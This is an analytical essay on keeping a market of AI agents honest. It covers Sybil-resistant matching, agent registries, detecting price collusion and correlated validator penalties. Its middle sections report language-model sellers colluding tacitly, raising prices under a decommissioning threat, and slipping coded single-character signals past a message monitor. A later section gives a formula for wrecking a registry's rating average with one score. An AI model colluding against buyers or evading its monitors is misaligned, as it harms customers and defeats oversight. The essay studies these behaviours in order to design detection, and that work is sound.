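*Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a plan by Joel_m and umarkhaneth for Gitcoin's twentieth round, argues that a formula based only on donations can't remove every gain from splitting without also abolishing the matching. Suppose nobody could gain by splitting a donation across several accounts. The formula can't tell two real donors, Alice and Bob, from two accounts of one person, so it would have to treat them as a single donor who gave the total. Repeating this step merges all the donors into one, and a single donor gets no match.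 A protocol must therefore either use other information about the donors or accept some gain from splitting.

Gitcoin's matching formula can be expanded into a sum over pairs of donors, so it can give less weight to pairs that behave alike. If 207 donors each gave $1, the ordinary match would be 207 × 206, or $42,642. Giving every pair a weight of one hundredth would reduce the match to $426. Gitcoin's version, connection-oriented cluster matching, has the same purpose but calculates similarity in a more elaborate way.

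Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested the method on data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the donations of each of the ten largest donors among as many as 100 accounts, without adding money. In the worst case, 1,000 false accounts gained a project an extra 0.2 percentage points of funding. They warn that they did not try every way of making accounts look different. Gitcoin was still using the method three rounds later, according to its *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results*.

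The method's accuracy is unknown, because Gitcoin has no list of confirmed people and confirmed Sybil accounts to check it against. Compared with the ordinary formula, the method moved about 180,000 DAI, a stablecoin, between projects. To judge whether the money had moved toward more legitimate projects, a member of the team scored each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5.

Applying the discount doesn't require accusing anyone of collusion, but it also reduces matching funds for projects whose donors are genuine but similar. If the 207 donors were members of a real club, their project would lose most of its match. Gitcoin defends this by arguing that such donors' preferences would still differ from those of the wider community. The discount therefore reflects a decision about whose preferences should count, and it would be hard to justify as a finding of fraud.

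In the market of 1,000 agents, the same idea suits the panel of reporters better than the sellers, whose prices are not votes that can be discounted. If eleven of the 21 reporters share a funder, the contract could count them together as one report, and the other ten would then control the median. If the eleven were actually strangers who used the same exchange, the published rate would lose little accuracy and nobody would lose a bond. The contract would have to measure similarity by funding and timing rather than by reported values, because honest reporters are supposed to agree. For sellers, the market could instead limit the share of orders that goes to any one cluster. Some networks use a related approach to penalise validators more when many fail at once, without deciding which ones belong together.

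### Agents that run on the same model

Human donors who behave exactly alike are suspicious, but AI agents may also behave alike because they run on the same language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a collection of tests, the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so newer agents may be more alike than the models in the study.

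Models from different companies also share some errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four answered the same six incorrectly. The sample is small, and a comparison with chance, based on 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

A detector therefore needs to know how much agreement to expect from unrelated agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate this for test questions. Each model answers every question five times, so any two models have 25 pairs of answers per question. The method counts the pairs in which both models chose the same wrong answer, then compares that count with the number expected from how often other models choose that answer. In the market, a detector would compare two suspected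 sellers with what other agents charge under the same conditions, rather than assume that honest prices are unrelated.

Agents that share only a model may behave differently from agents that also share a set-up, such as a prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether groups of questions tend to go right or wrong together. Ali found no such pattern when one model's answers were independent draws. The pattern appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. If pricing worked the same way, which Ali did not test, two owners of the same model would charge similar prices on average, but their day-to-day deviations from that average would be unrelated. Matching deviations would point to a common seed, a common prompt or contact between the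 agents.

Even a shared prompt would be weak evidence that agents have one owner, because many agents seem to come from templates. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 registered agents, but only 14,530 of these descriptions were distinct, and 50 of those covered 77.3 per cent of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates accounted for most of the described agents, yet the top 1 per cent of wallets owned only 12.1 per cent of agents. This pattern could come from thousands of customers using a popular product, or from a few owners using thousands of wallets.

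All these measurements concern test answers or descriptions. Before setting any threshold, the market's designer would have to test how closely separate agents on one model match in prices or freight reports.

### What an agent registry records

A registry can give each agent a lasting identity, but that may not be enough to show which accounts belong to one group. ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, specifies three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores ratings from other accounts. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no deployment of it on a main network by 13 May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the validation registry because it held too little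 data.

An entry in the identity registry does not prove that a working agent exists. Most of the 173,473 registrations across three blockchains were placeholders or copies of a template, and only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and a declared service. The entry also does not prove who controls the agent. One party can register any number of identities and, because each is a transferable token, can sell them with their ratings.

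The ratings are even weaker evidence. The contract stops an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can fund a new account and rate the agent from there. Two owners could also praise each other's agents without breaking the rule. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. A rating cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 in fees.

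The registry's built-in average makes manipulation easier still, because the contract accepts almost any number as a score. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker needs only one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting scores to 0–100 would block this attack, but one extra rating of 100 would still raise the typical agent's average above 90.

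Xiong and colleagues used funding trees to flag 73.5 per cent of raters on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as Sybil accounts. Without those accounts' ratings, 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent of rated agents, respectively, would have no ratings left. These shares measure common funding, not proven fraud. The filter they describe removes smart contracts from the list of funders, but an exchange's payout wallet is normally an ordinary account, so the exchange's customers could end up in one group. The largest groups also show signs of automation, such as repeated scores and labels, so large-scale manipulation is likely even if the shares are too high.

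*AgentValve* (2026) discusses what happens when an agent uses a seller's rating score to decide whether to pay. The registry does not limit how much the buyer can lose, even if somebody bought the score cheaply. A market would do better to limit the size of an order by the seller's bond than by the seller's ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment and limiting the influence of each funder. Both would make it more expensive to fake a reputation. But an owner can buy an answer from their own agent and get the money back, and a limit per funder would restrict a large exchange's customers as if they were one person, because the exchange funds all their accounts.

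### What costly identities do to privacy and open entry

A protocol can also make each identity harder to obtain, as the $10,000 bond does. But the bond keeps out a student with a good shipping model and $2,000, while an established company could easily afford it for 40 accounts.

Requiring past activity can also exclude newcomers. Gitcoin scores accounts from 0 to 100 by comparing their history with that of accounts it believes to be human or Sybil. This replaced a system that required donors to connect several identity providers, which many found too difficult. One user objected that the new community he was bringing in had done very little on Ethereum and would probably not qualify for matching, and a team member agreed that this was a gap. Newly built agents have the same problem because they have no history, although an owner willing to wait can let 40 accounts age for a year before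 using them.

Identity checks target the owner more directly, but they are also inconclusive. Linea required airdrop users to complete a check that they were human. Nansen then flagged 50.45 per cent of the 1,297,203 remaining addresses, and still flagged 39.85 per cent after raising its thresholds to spare people who simply had several wallets. Either the check missed many duplicates or the clustering wrongly grouped many people. For agents, such a check would also need a limit on how many accounts one person may run, and owners could get around that limit by paying others to lend their names.

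Connecting a name to a blockchain account can cause a permanent loss of privacy, because anyone can then read the account's whole history. For a seller, that would include every quote and payment. A company could check owners privately and issue each a credential that proves only that the holder has passed and has not already used up its allowance. But the company would still decide who may take part, and buyers would have to trust it not to sell extra credentials. The market could reduce what is at stake by letting unverified agents take small orders against small bonds, and requiring stronger proof only from those that want large orders or a seat on the reporting panel.

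## Can coordinated pricing be told apart from ordinary competition?

Honest sellers with the same costs can raise and lower their prices together, just as a coalition can. So can sellers that react to the same data feed at the same moment, or that match a competitor's price within seconds to avoid losing customers. A detector has little more than the recorded prices, sales and times to distinguish these sellers from a coalition.

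### Two price rises that look the same

Suppose A, B and C sell shipping data for Rotterdam, while D, E and F sell it for Singapore. Each seller spends 4 cents to produce an answer and charges 5 cents. Buyers at each port buy 3,000 answers a day, divided equally among the three sellers. Then the company that supplies satellite images of Rotterdam raises its prices, so an answer now costs A, B and C 7 cents to produce. Within an hour, all three charge 8 cents. D, E and F also raise their price to 8 cents within an hour, although their costs have not changed. At the new price, buyers at each port buy 2,400 answers a day.

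| Per seller | A, B and C | D, E and F | On the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 cents, then 8 | 5 cents, then 8 | Yes |
| Answers sold per day | 1,000, then 800 | 1,000, then 800 | Yes |
| Revenue per day | $50, then $64 | $50, then $64 | Yes |
| Cost per answer | 4 cents, then 7 | 4 cents throughout | No |
| Profit per day | $10, then $8 | $10, then $32 | No |

The two groups differ in what they could gain by cutting their prices. Suppose prices move in whole cents, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, and each cent off the price brings in 200 more orders a day. If D cut its price to 7 cents, it would sell 2,600 answers at a profit of 3 cents each and earn $78 a day until E and F responded. A would earn nothing if it cut its price, so it has no reason to. D gives up a large short-term gain by not cutting its price. It may have an agreement with E and F, or it may simply expect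 them to retaliate.

That comparison depends on the sellers' costs, which are not recorded on the chain. If sellers paid their suppliers in stablecoins, the public payments would give some idea of those costs. But D, E and F could overstate their costs by paying inflated prices to a company they own.

### Four signals and their formulas

Competition authorities have long screened markets for suspicious patterns. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators of wholesale electricity markets look for prices that bunch together and for several producers withholding capacity at once. The regulators then investigate the flagged companies more closely. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a detector for language-model agents from four such signals. Their agents choose how much to produce, but the first two signals work equally well with prices.

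In the formulas below, σ is a standard deviation and μ an average.

| Signal | What the detector computes | Value for either group of three | An honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous moves | Whether at least K sellers change price by X per cent or more in the same direction in one round | All three rise by 60 per cent | A supplier raised its charges |
| Collapse of dispersion | Whether σ/μ of the sellers' prices stays below a threshold for L rounds | 0 | The sellers offer the same product |
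| Concentration (the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, HHI) | s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where s is a seller's share of sales | 0.33 | Few sellers can cover the port |
| Specialisation (coefficient of variation, CV) | σ/μ of one seller's sales across products | 1, if the products are answers about the two ports | The seller has equipment at only one port |

All four values are the same for both groups, because the recorded prices and sales are the same. Combining the signals does not help, since each would flag A, B and C as readily as D, E and F.

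Measuring concentration also requires knowing who owns the accounts. If 40 separate sellers share a port equally, its HHI is 0.025, but if one owner runs all 40, the true figure is 1. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in the auctions where specialist bidders compete to supply Ethereum's blocks. Forty bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and counting operators instead of identities raised the HHI by 247.5 per cent.

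### Why the benchmark needs private costs

The signals mean little until the detector compares them with what competition would produce. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price or quantity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure how far HHI and CV exceed it:

excess = (observed − Nash) / Nash

The simulated market has two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity produced. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, so some specialisation is normal under competition. The coefficient of variation (CV) of each firm's output across the two products is 0.27, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI)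 is 0.54.

Now suppose each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, roughly the split that language-model agents often settled on in the 2024 experiment the researchers were replicating. The CV rises to 0.88, an excess of about 2.2, which counts as severe collusion on the researchers' scale. But if the true costs were $20 and $60, competition alone would lead each firm to make 80 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The 80/5 split would then be slightly less specialised than the competitive outcome. The same public record could therefore support a finding of collusion or of competition, depending on the firms' private costs.

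The CV formula also fails when each firm's costs are the same for both products. Competing firms would then make equal amounts of each, so the benchmark CV would be zero and calculating the excess would mean dividing by zero.

The researchers could calculate the equilibrium because they had chosen the costs and the demand themselves. The market's contract would have no data on costs and only partial data on demand. It would record how many answers buyers bought at 8 cents, but not how many they would have bought at 6 cents.

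Comparing each seller's price with the market average doesn't require knowing sellers' costs. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which learning programs were penalised for pricing above the average, and collusion almost disappeared as the penalty grew. The rule would probably be less effective against a coalition that covers a whole port. If all 40 sellers charge 8 cents, the port's average is 8 cents and nobody exceeds it. A seller with fresher data and higher prices would be easier to penalise than the coalition.

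### How closely honest sellers move together

A detector could instead learn how similar honest sellers' prices usually are, and flag only prices that are more alike than that. Xu and colleagues tried this on 24 days of Ethereum auction data, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated for each pair of bidders. Many pairs that they treated as honest were strongly correlated. To limit false positives to 5 per cent, the detector had to ignore any correlation below a cut-off that they put between 0.50 and 0.81.

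A longer record does not lower that cut-off. More data reduces chance correlations, but these bidders really do behave alike, so their correlation would remain after years of monitoring. The researchers estimate that five colluding bidders could stay at the cut-off and still take between 4.6 and 10.6 per cent of the auction's revenue. Honest sellers would also suffer from false flags. Forty honest sellers form 780 pairs, so a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest pairs would flag about 39 of them.

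Xu and colleagues also measured how much sharing a language model makes agents' bids alike, which the studies of shared test errors did not settle. They ran 20 models in a simulated auction, each under three different prompts. After removing the effect of information that all bidders saw, they found an average correlation of 0.053 between the bids of two agents on the same model, and almost none between agents on different models. The same-model correlation is far below the cut-off for the Ethereum bidders, so in this auction at least, a shared model alone would rarely have triggered a detector with that cut-off. Xu and colleagues also prove that tests that examine one agent's prices at a time cannot detect every form of profitable coordination.

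Language-model sellers can follow each other's prices closely without charging high prices. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents compete for 300 rounds per run, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. With a prompt that stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits, the average price ended above the Nash level in 76 per cent of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5 per cent. With the other prompt, which said that undercutting a competitor can increase sales, 29 per cent of runs ended above the Nash level. When one firm in a run charged more, the other usually did too, even though many runs stayed close to the competitive price. A detector based on synchronous moves could easily have flagged the sellers in those runs.

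The order in which sellers react offers more information. Garra was repeating an experiment by Fish and colleagues, who had fitted this equation to the prices of GPT-4 agents:

pᵢ(t) = α + γ pᵢ(t−1) + δ pⱼ(t−1) + error

Here pᵢ is one seller's price and pⱼ its competitor's. A positive δ means that a seller tends to raise or lower its price after its competitor does the same. Fish and colleagues found this pattern, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Costs were constant in their main simulation, so changes in cost could not explain it. In a live market, honest sellers that pass on the same cost increase a few hours apart would also produce a positive δ.

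Fish and colleagues then returned finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed worry about a price war, and reran them. The agent set a higher price, which suggests that its worry about retaliation helped keep prices up. An outside observer, such as a market's contract, can't run this test because it can't rewind a seller or edit its notes.

### Testing whether a seller could have earned more

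D could have earned $78 a day at 7 cents but earned $32 at 8 cents, a difference of $46. Economists and computer scientists call such a missed gain regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed auditing pricing software by estimating its regret from its own records. For a seller with cost c, average regret over T rounds is

R(c) = max over r of (1/T) Σₜ [(r(pₜ) − c) xₜ(r(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

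where pₜ is the price in round t and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p, given what its competitors actually charged. The rule r replaces each price with another, for example "charge 7 cents whenever you charged 8". The auditor looks for the rule that would have increased profit the most. A seller passes if even the best rule would have gained it very little.

This standard allows prices to move together. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher. None could gain by charging a different price, so none has regret. A's regret is also zero, because 8 cents is the best price it can charge with a cost of 7 cents, but D's is $46 a day. Under this standard, D is not excused even if E and F would have retaliated, although US law generally does not punish sellers that follow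 each other's prices without an agreement.

The chain publicly records prices and completed sales, but the test also requires an estimate of what the seller would have sold at other prices. An auditor can estimate this if the seller sometimes picks its price at random and reports the probability of each choice. The 2024 method required every possible price to have some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tries, its method assumes the sales figures that would make the seller look worst, and the seller passes if its regret is still low. The seller would normally have to log the probabilities itself, though an auditor can approximate them from a run of prices if the seller adjusts its pricing slowly.

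The auditor also needs a range of plausible costs, and judges the seller by the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. If the auditor knows only that an answer about Singapore costs between 3 and 8 cents, it has to allow for a cost of 7 cents. D's regret is zero at that cost, so D passes.

Hartline and colleagues reproduced this failure in a simulation. Two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 set prices by Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. In most of 100 runs, they ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the best-paying competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the researchers' example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. An auditor that considered 0.30 plausible would therefore have passed a seller charging well above the competitive price. *The Economics of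 No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) lists the same problem as a source of false negatives. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the particular market, or requiring pricing software to log the cost its user entered, though a contract could only store such a log, not verify it.

An audit that only compares a seller's earnings with what the best single fixed price would have earned is simpler, but too weak. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which programs that meet this standard reached competitive prices, but it also proves that programs can meet it while prices are arbitrarily high.

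The market would have to audit every seller. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites work in which one seller uses a low-regret algorithm, its competitor plans around it, and prices still rise above the competitive level. Hartline and colleagues reply that the competitor would fail their audit. If all sellers meet the stricter standard, the outcome is fully competitive, according to a result cited in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025).

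Honest sellers can fail the audit by pricing badly. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a company has no sensible reason to use a poor one. The argument is weaker for language-model agents. An owner might tell an agent to keep prices steady because customers dislike surprises, and the agent would then miss many small gains without colluding with anyone. Refusing the agent large orders until its pricing improves might be reasonable, but taking its $10,000 bond would be harsh.

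The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Hartline and colleagues say that their method suits markets with frequent transactions and plenty of data. The simulation ran for a million rounds, although that is not a minimum. A seller that set one price an hour would need 114 years to complete that many. If each sale counted as a round, a seller with 800 sales a day would need more than three years.

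### An experiment with automatic sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions based on market-structure signals change what agents do. In each run, two language-model agents controlled one firm each in a two-product market and decided every round how much of each product to make. Each agent saw up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices, profits and market shares, and kept notes for later rounds, but could not message the other agent. The researchers tested all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with itself, and ran every pairing 15 times under each of three regimes.

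The first regime had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's prompt included a prohibition on coordinating quantities, dividing the market or restricting output, and a warning that its decisions might be monitored.

The third regime added enforcement. A program with fixed thresholds checked the four signals every round, without using a language model. Another program applied the sanctions:

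- A warning carried no financial penalty.
- Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit as violations continued, with a minimum of $200.
- Suspension stopped a firm's production for a fixed period, for example five rounds.

After two consecutive clean rounds, a firm earned a credit that reduced a fine. Warnings and suspensions expired. Every round, both agents received a notice with each firm's status and advice on how to return to good standing.

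The researchers assigned each run to a tier from 0 to 4 based on its excess HHI and CV. Any positive excess put a run in at least tier 1, and an excess CV above 1.5 or an excess HHI above 0.8 was enough for tier 4 (severe collusion).

| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written prohibition | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
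| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean excess HHI | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean excess CV (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The mean tier fell under automatic sanctions in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairs of different models behaved much like pairs of the same model.

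The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Across all runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended a firm 12 times.

### What the Cournot experiment does not settle

The experiment, named after the Cournot model of firms that compete on quantity, is good evidence that agents that ignore a prohibition can still respond to enforcement. It is less clear that they stopped colluding. The notices told agents to spread their production across both products, and the researchers measured success largely by how evenly the agents did so. An agent could improve its score by following that advice without competing any harder. The main comparison also didn't include a regime with notices but no fines, so it can't separate their effects.

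The profits raise a further doubt. At the Nash quantities, the two firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so they would reach the mean total of $79,829 recorded without rules in fewer than 28 rounds. The experiment being replicated lasted 50 rounds. If these runs were as long, the supposedly colluding firms earned little more than half the Nash profit. They may have divided the market and still produced too much to benefit from doing so. Profits also fell under the sanctions, but fines account for part of that fall, and the pooled results do not include the prices buyers paid.

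The most important missing number for a protocol that takes bonds is how often the detector accuses honest firms. The researchers say they set the thresholds using economic theory and pilot runs, aiming to keep false positives low. But neither their results nor their appendices give a false-positive rate for firms known to be competing.

The published figures can't fill this gap. None of the 270 runs fell into tier 0, so the experiment has no group rated free of collusion on its own scale. Of the 90 runs where sanctions were possible, 43 ended in tier 1. Only nine of the 90 had no enforcement, so at least 34 of those 43 included a warning or a fine. The sanctions may have brought these firms back to near-competitive behaviour, or the program may have sanctioned firms that had barely departed from it.

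Researchers could test the detector directly with little effort. They could write simple programs that always choose the competitive quantities, add random variation and cost shocks, and count how many the detector wrongly flags. Until someone does this, the detector's record gives no basis for deciding how much collateral a flagged agent should lose.

The enforcement was also much easier than it would be on a blockchain. The researchers' own software deducted fines from simulated profits. It kept a permanent log and a public rule file but used no smart contracts. The agents had no bond to withdraw and could not return under a new account. The researchers fixed the rules before the main runs, which guards against adjusting them to fit the results, but they acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

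Collusion is also easier with two firms than with many. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that coordination among language-model agents takes longer to emerge and becomes less robust as sellers are added. For agents told to value future profits, the reported gain was 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a language-model agent with a Q-learning program prevented sustained collusion because neither could interpret the other's signals. Mixing language models made little difference in the Cournot experiment, so variety may hinder collusion only when sellers use different kinds of pricing software. The 40 sellers at a busy port may find tacit collusion difficult, so if their prices stay high, a common owner or a private channel is a more likely explanation.

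### Messages, instructions and new competitors

Sellers that can talk to each other coordinate more easily. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents. The goods cost sellers $80 and were worth $100 to buyers, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and trades occurred whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price.

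When GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and became more alike as the session went on. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Trade prices differed less, at $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. The uncertainty ranges overlap, with only ten sessions in each condition. Sellers who could message one another made less total profit, apparently because they completed fewer trades. A detector based on falling price dispersion would therefore have flagged sellers whose coordination was not raising their total profit.

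Instructions from an owner had a larger effect than messages. In some sessions, each seller's prompt included a note from its chief executive threatening to decommission the agent if it did not keep profit margins healthy. The average trade price rose to $96.26, and asking prices became more uniform. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this may not always have been collusion, since the same threat could have made each seller reluctant to lower its price. In the market of 1,000 agents, 40 independent owners who all told their agents to protect margins could produce the same pattern.

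The researchers also had a language model monitor the sellers' messages, which it could limit to five characters each if it found strong signs of collusion. The average trade price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as a downward arrow. When sellers faced both the monitor and the chief executive's threat, the average price was $96.16, almost as high as with the threat alone. Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the effects may differ in size for newer agents.

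Garra compared three ways of bringing prices down. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered prices but left some of them above the Nash level. Deducting expected damages from sellers' profits worked better, bringing prices close to that level, but calculating the overcharge requires a competitive price for comparison. Adding a third seller that competed for customers, which Garra calls a random entrant, had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the Nash benchmark for the enlarged market.

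The operator could help the shipping-data market without having to prove collusion by offering a temporary subsidy to a new seller at any port where prices rose sharply. In Singapore, a new seller with costs of 4 cents could charge 6 and make a profit, so D, E and F would have to lower their prices or lose customers. In Rotterdam, a new seller would pay the same satellite bill as A, B and C and could not stay below 7 cents once the subsidy ended. The operator would learn something about costs that it can't learn from the quotes, and no honest seller would lose its bond because of a mistaken accusation. But this would take time, and it would work only where new sellers could get the necessary data.

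## Can validators be penalised for failing together without naming a group?

Linking accounts to one owner is difficult, but a protocol can penalise a group without working out who belongs to it. Suppose one company runs 30 of the market's 100 validators in a single data centre under 30 different names. A power cut would take all 30 offline at once, while validators with separate owners and equipment would mostly fail at different times. The protocol can therefore apply a correlation penalty, which increases the penalty for a fault when validators holding more stake commit the same fault at the same time.

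Penalising each validator according to its own size would be simpler, but designers at Cosmos, a family of blockchains, pointed out that large validators would split their stake among many accounts to pay a lower rate on each. A correlation penalty counts all the stake that fails together, so 30 accounts that each hold 1 per cent of the stake pay as much in total as one account that holds 30 per cent.

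The idea works only if validators with the same operator tend to fail together. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Buterin (2024) tested this on Ethereum. He took groups of validators with publicly known operators and counted the pairs within each group that missed a vote in the same time slot. He then repeated the count after replacing each validator with a random one that had a similar failure rate. Among validators that had voted correctly the time before, the real groups had 14.9 million joint failures and the random groups had 8.4 million. Among validators that had already missed the previous vote, the figures were 6.5 million and 6.0 million. Validators with the same operator therefore failed together much more often than random ones during brief interruptions, but only slightly more often during longer outages.

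Failures can also spread between companies. *Efficiency vs Resilience* compares how 16 professional operators and 322 solo validators, who use their own equipment, performed after the staking company Kiln took many of its validators offline because of a security breach. Kiln's performance fell furthest, but several other professional operators also did much worse than usual, while the solo validators did not. A correlation penalty would have penalised all the professional operators that failed, even though they had different owners.

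### Correlation penalties already in force

Ethereum applies one to validators that sign conflicting votes. Such a validator loses a small part of its stake at once and a further part about 18 days later. The second loss depends on how much other stake the network slashed in the 18 days before and after the fault, as the explainer *Diseconomies of Scale* describes. If S is the share of all stake slashed in that window, the second loss is

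stake × min(3S, 1)

A validator therefore loses everything once a third of the stake is involved. *Staking Penalties on Ethereum's Consensus Layer*, an analysis on the forum of the lending service Aave, notes that rounding used to reduce this charge to zero when S was below about 1.04 per cent. The Pectra upgrade later corrected the rounding and reduced the initial penalty.

On Polkadot, another large network, the penalty rises with the square of the share of validators that sign conflicting messages. If x of the n validators do so, each loses min((3x/n)², 1) of the stake behind it, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*. The same document allows a penalty of up to 100 per cent for mass collusion and gives "signs of extensive coordination" as an example, but the formula covers only conflicting messages. For validators that stop responding, Parity, the company that develops Polkadot's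 main software, proposed a penalty of up to 0.1 per cent in isolated cases. It put simultaneous cases one level higher, among faults that can happen in good faith but show bad practice.

Ethereum also has a penalty for being offline, the inactivity leak, which applies only when the whole network is in trouble. Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. Validators with two-thirds of the stake must agree before a block becomes final. Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, describe how the leak starts when four epochs pass without a final block. Each validator then has a score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes. Its loss in each epoch is

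score × stake / 2²⁶

A validator that is inactive for t epochs loses roughly t²/2²⁵ of its stake, or 0.15 per cent after one day and 1.4 per cent after three.

| Share of the network that fails together | 1% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, conflicting votes (second loss only) | 3% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Polkadot, conflicting messages | 0.09% | 9% | 36% | 100% |
| Ethereum, 24 hours offline (leak only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15% |

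When a validator signs conflicting votes, the signatures prove that it broke a rule, and correlation with other validators' failures affects only the size of the penalty. The last row shows a gap in the rules for being offline. An operator with 20 per cent of Ethereum's stake whose validators all go offline for a day pays the same per validator as a person whose home internet fails for the same time.

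### How EIP-7716 would charge for a shared outage

dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, proposed to close this gap. EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the usual form for suggested changes to the network. They revised the proposal substantially in 2026, and the revised version works as follows.

Every validator votes once per epoch, in a slot the network assigns. The vote names two checkpoints, which are blocks that mark the start of an epoch. The source is a checkpoint the network has already accepted, and the target is the one the validator wants it to accept next. A validator counts as offline for the epoch unless at least one of these two parts of its vote is correct and on time.

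For each slot, the protocol adds up the offline stake and compares it with a moving average of the same quantity. It then moves the average towards the new value by 1/65,536 of the difference. At that rate, the average takes about 6.3 days to cover half the distance to a new level. The penalty factor is

factor = min(1 + 765 × e, 256)

where e is the amount by which offline stake exceeds the average, as a share of the stake normally assigned to a slot. If offline stake is at or below the average, e is zero and the factor is 1, so a validator that fails alone on an ordinary day pays what it pays now. The slope of 765 is three times 255, which makes the factor reach its limit of 256 when e is one-third, the point at which the inactivity leak takes over.

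If 10 per cent of the stake suddenly goes offline, the factor jumps to 1 + 765 × 0.1, or about 78. Each validator's loss rises much less than 78-fold, because the factor multiplies only the penalty for missing the target vote. The table shows the loss per 32 ETH of stake over 24 hours, using the reward rate and the price of $1,840 per ETH assumed in a July 2026 reply to Buterin's post.

| | Offline alone | Offline with 10% of stake |
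|---|---|---|
| Rewards not earned | $3.54 | $3.54 |
| Penalty for the missed source vote | $0.92 | $0.92 |
| Penalty for the missed target vote | $1.71 | about $125 |
| Total | $6.17 | about $130 |

The total is 21 times today's cost, or about three and a half weeks of rewards. One validator would lose 0.22 per cent of its stake, and an operator with 10 per cent of all stake would lose about 9,000 ETH.

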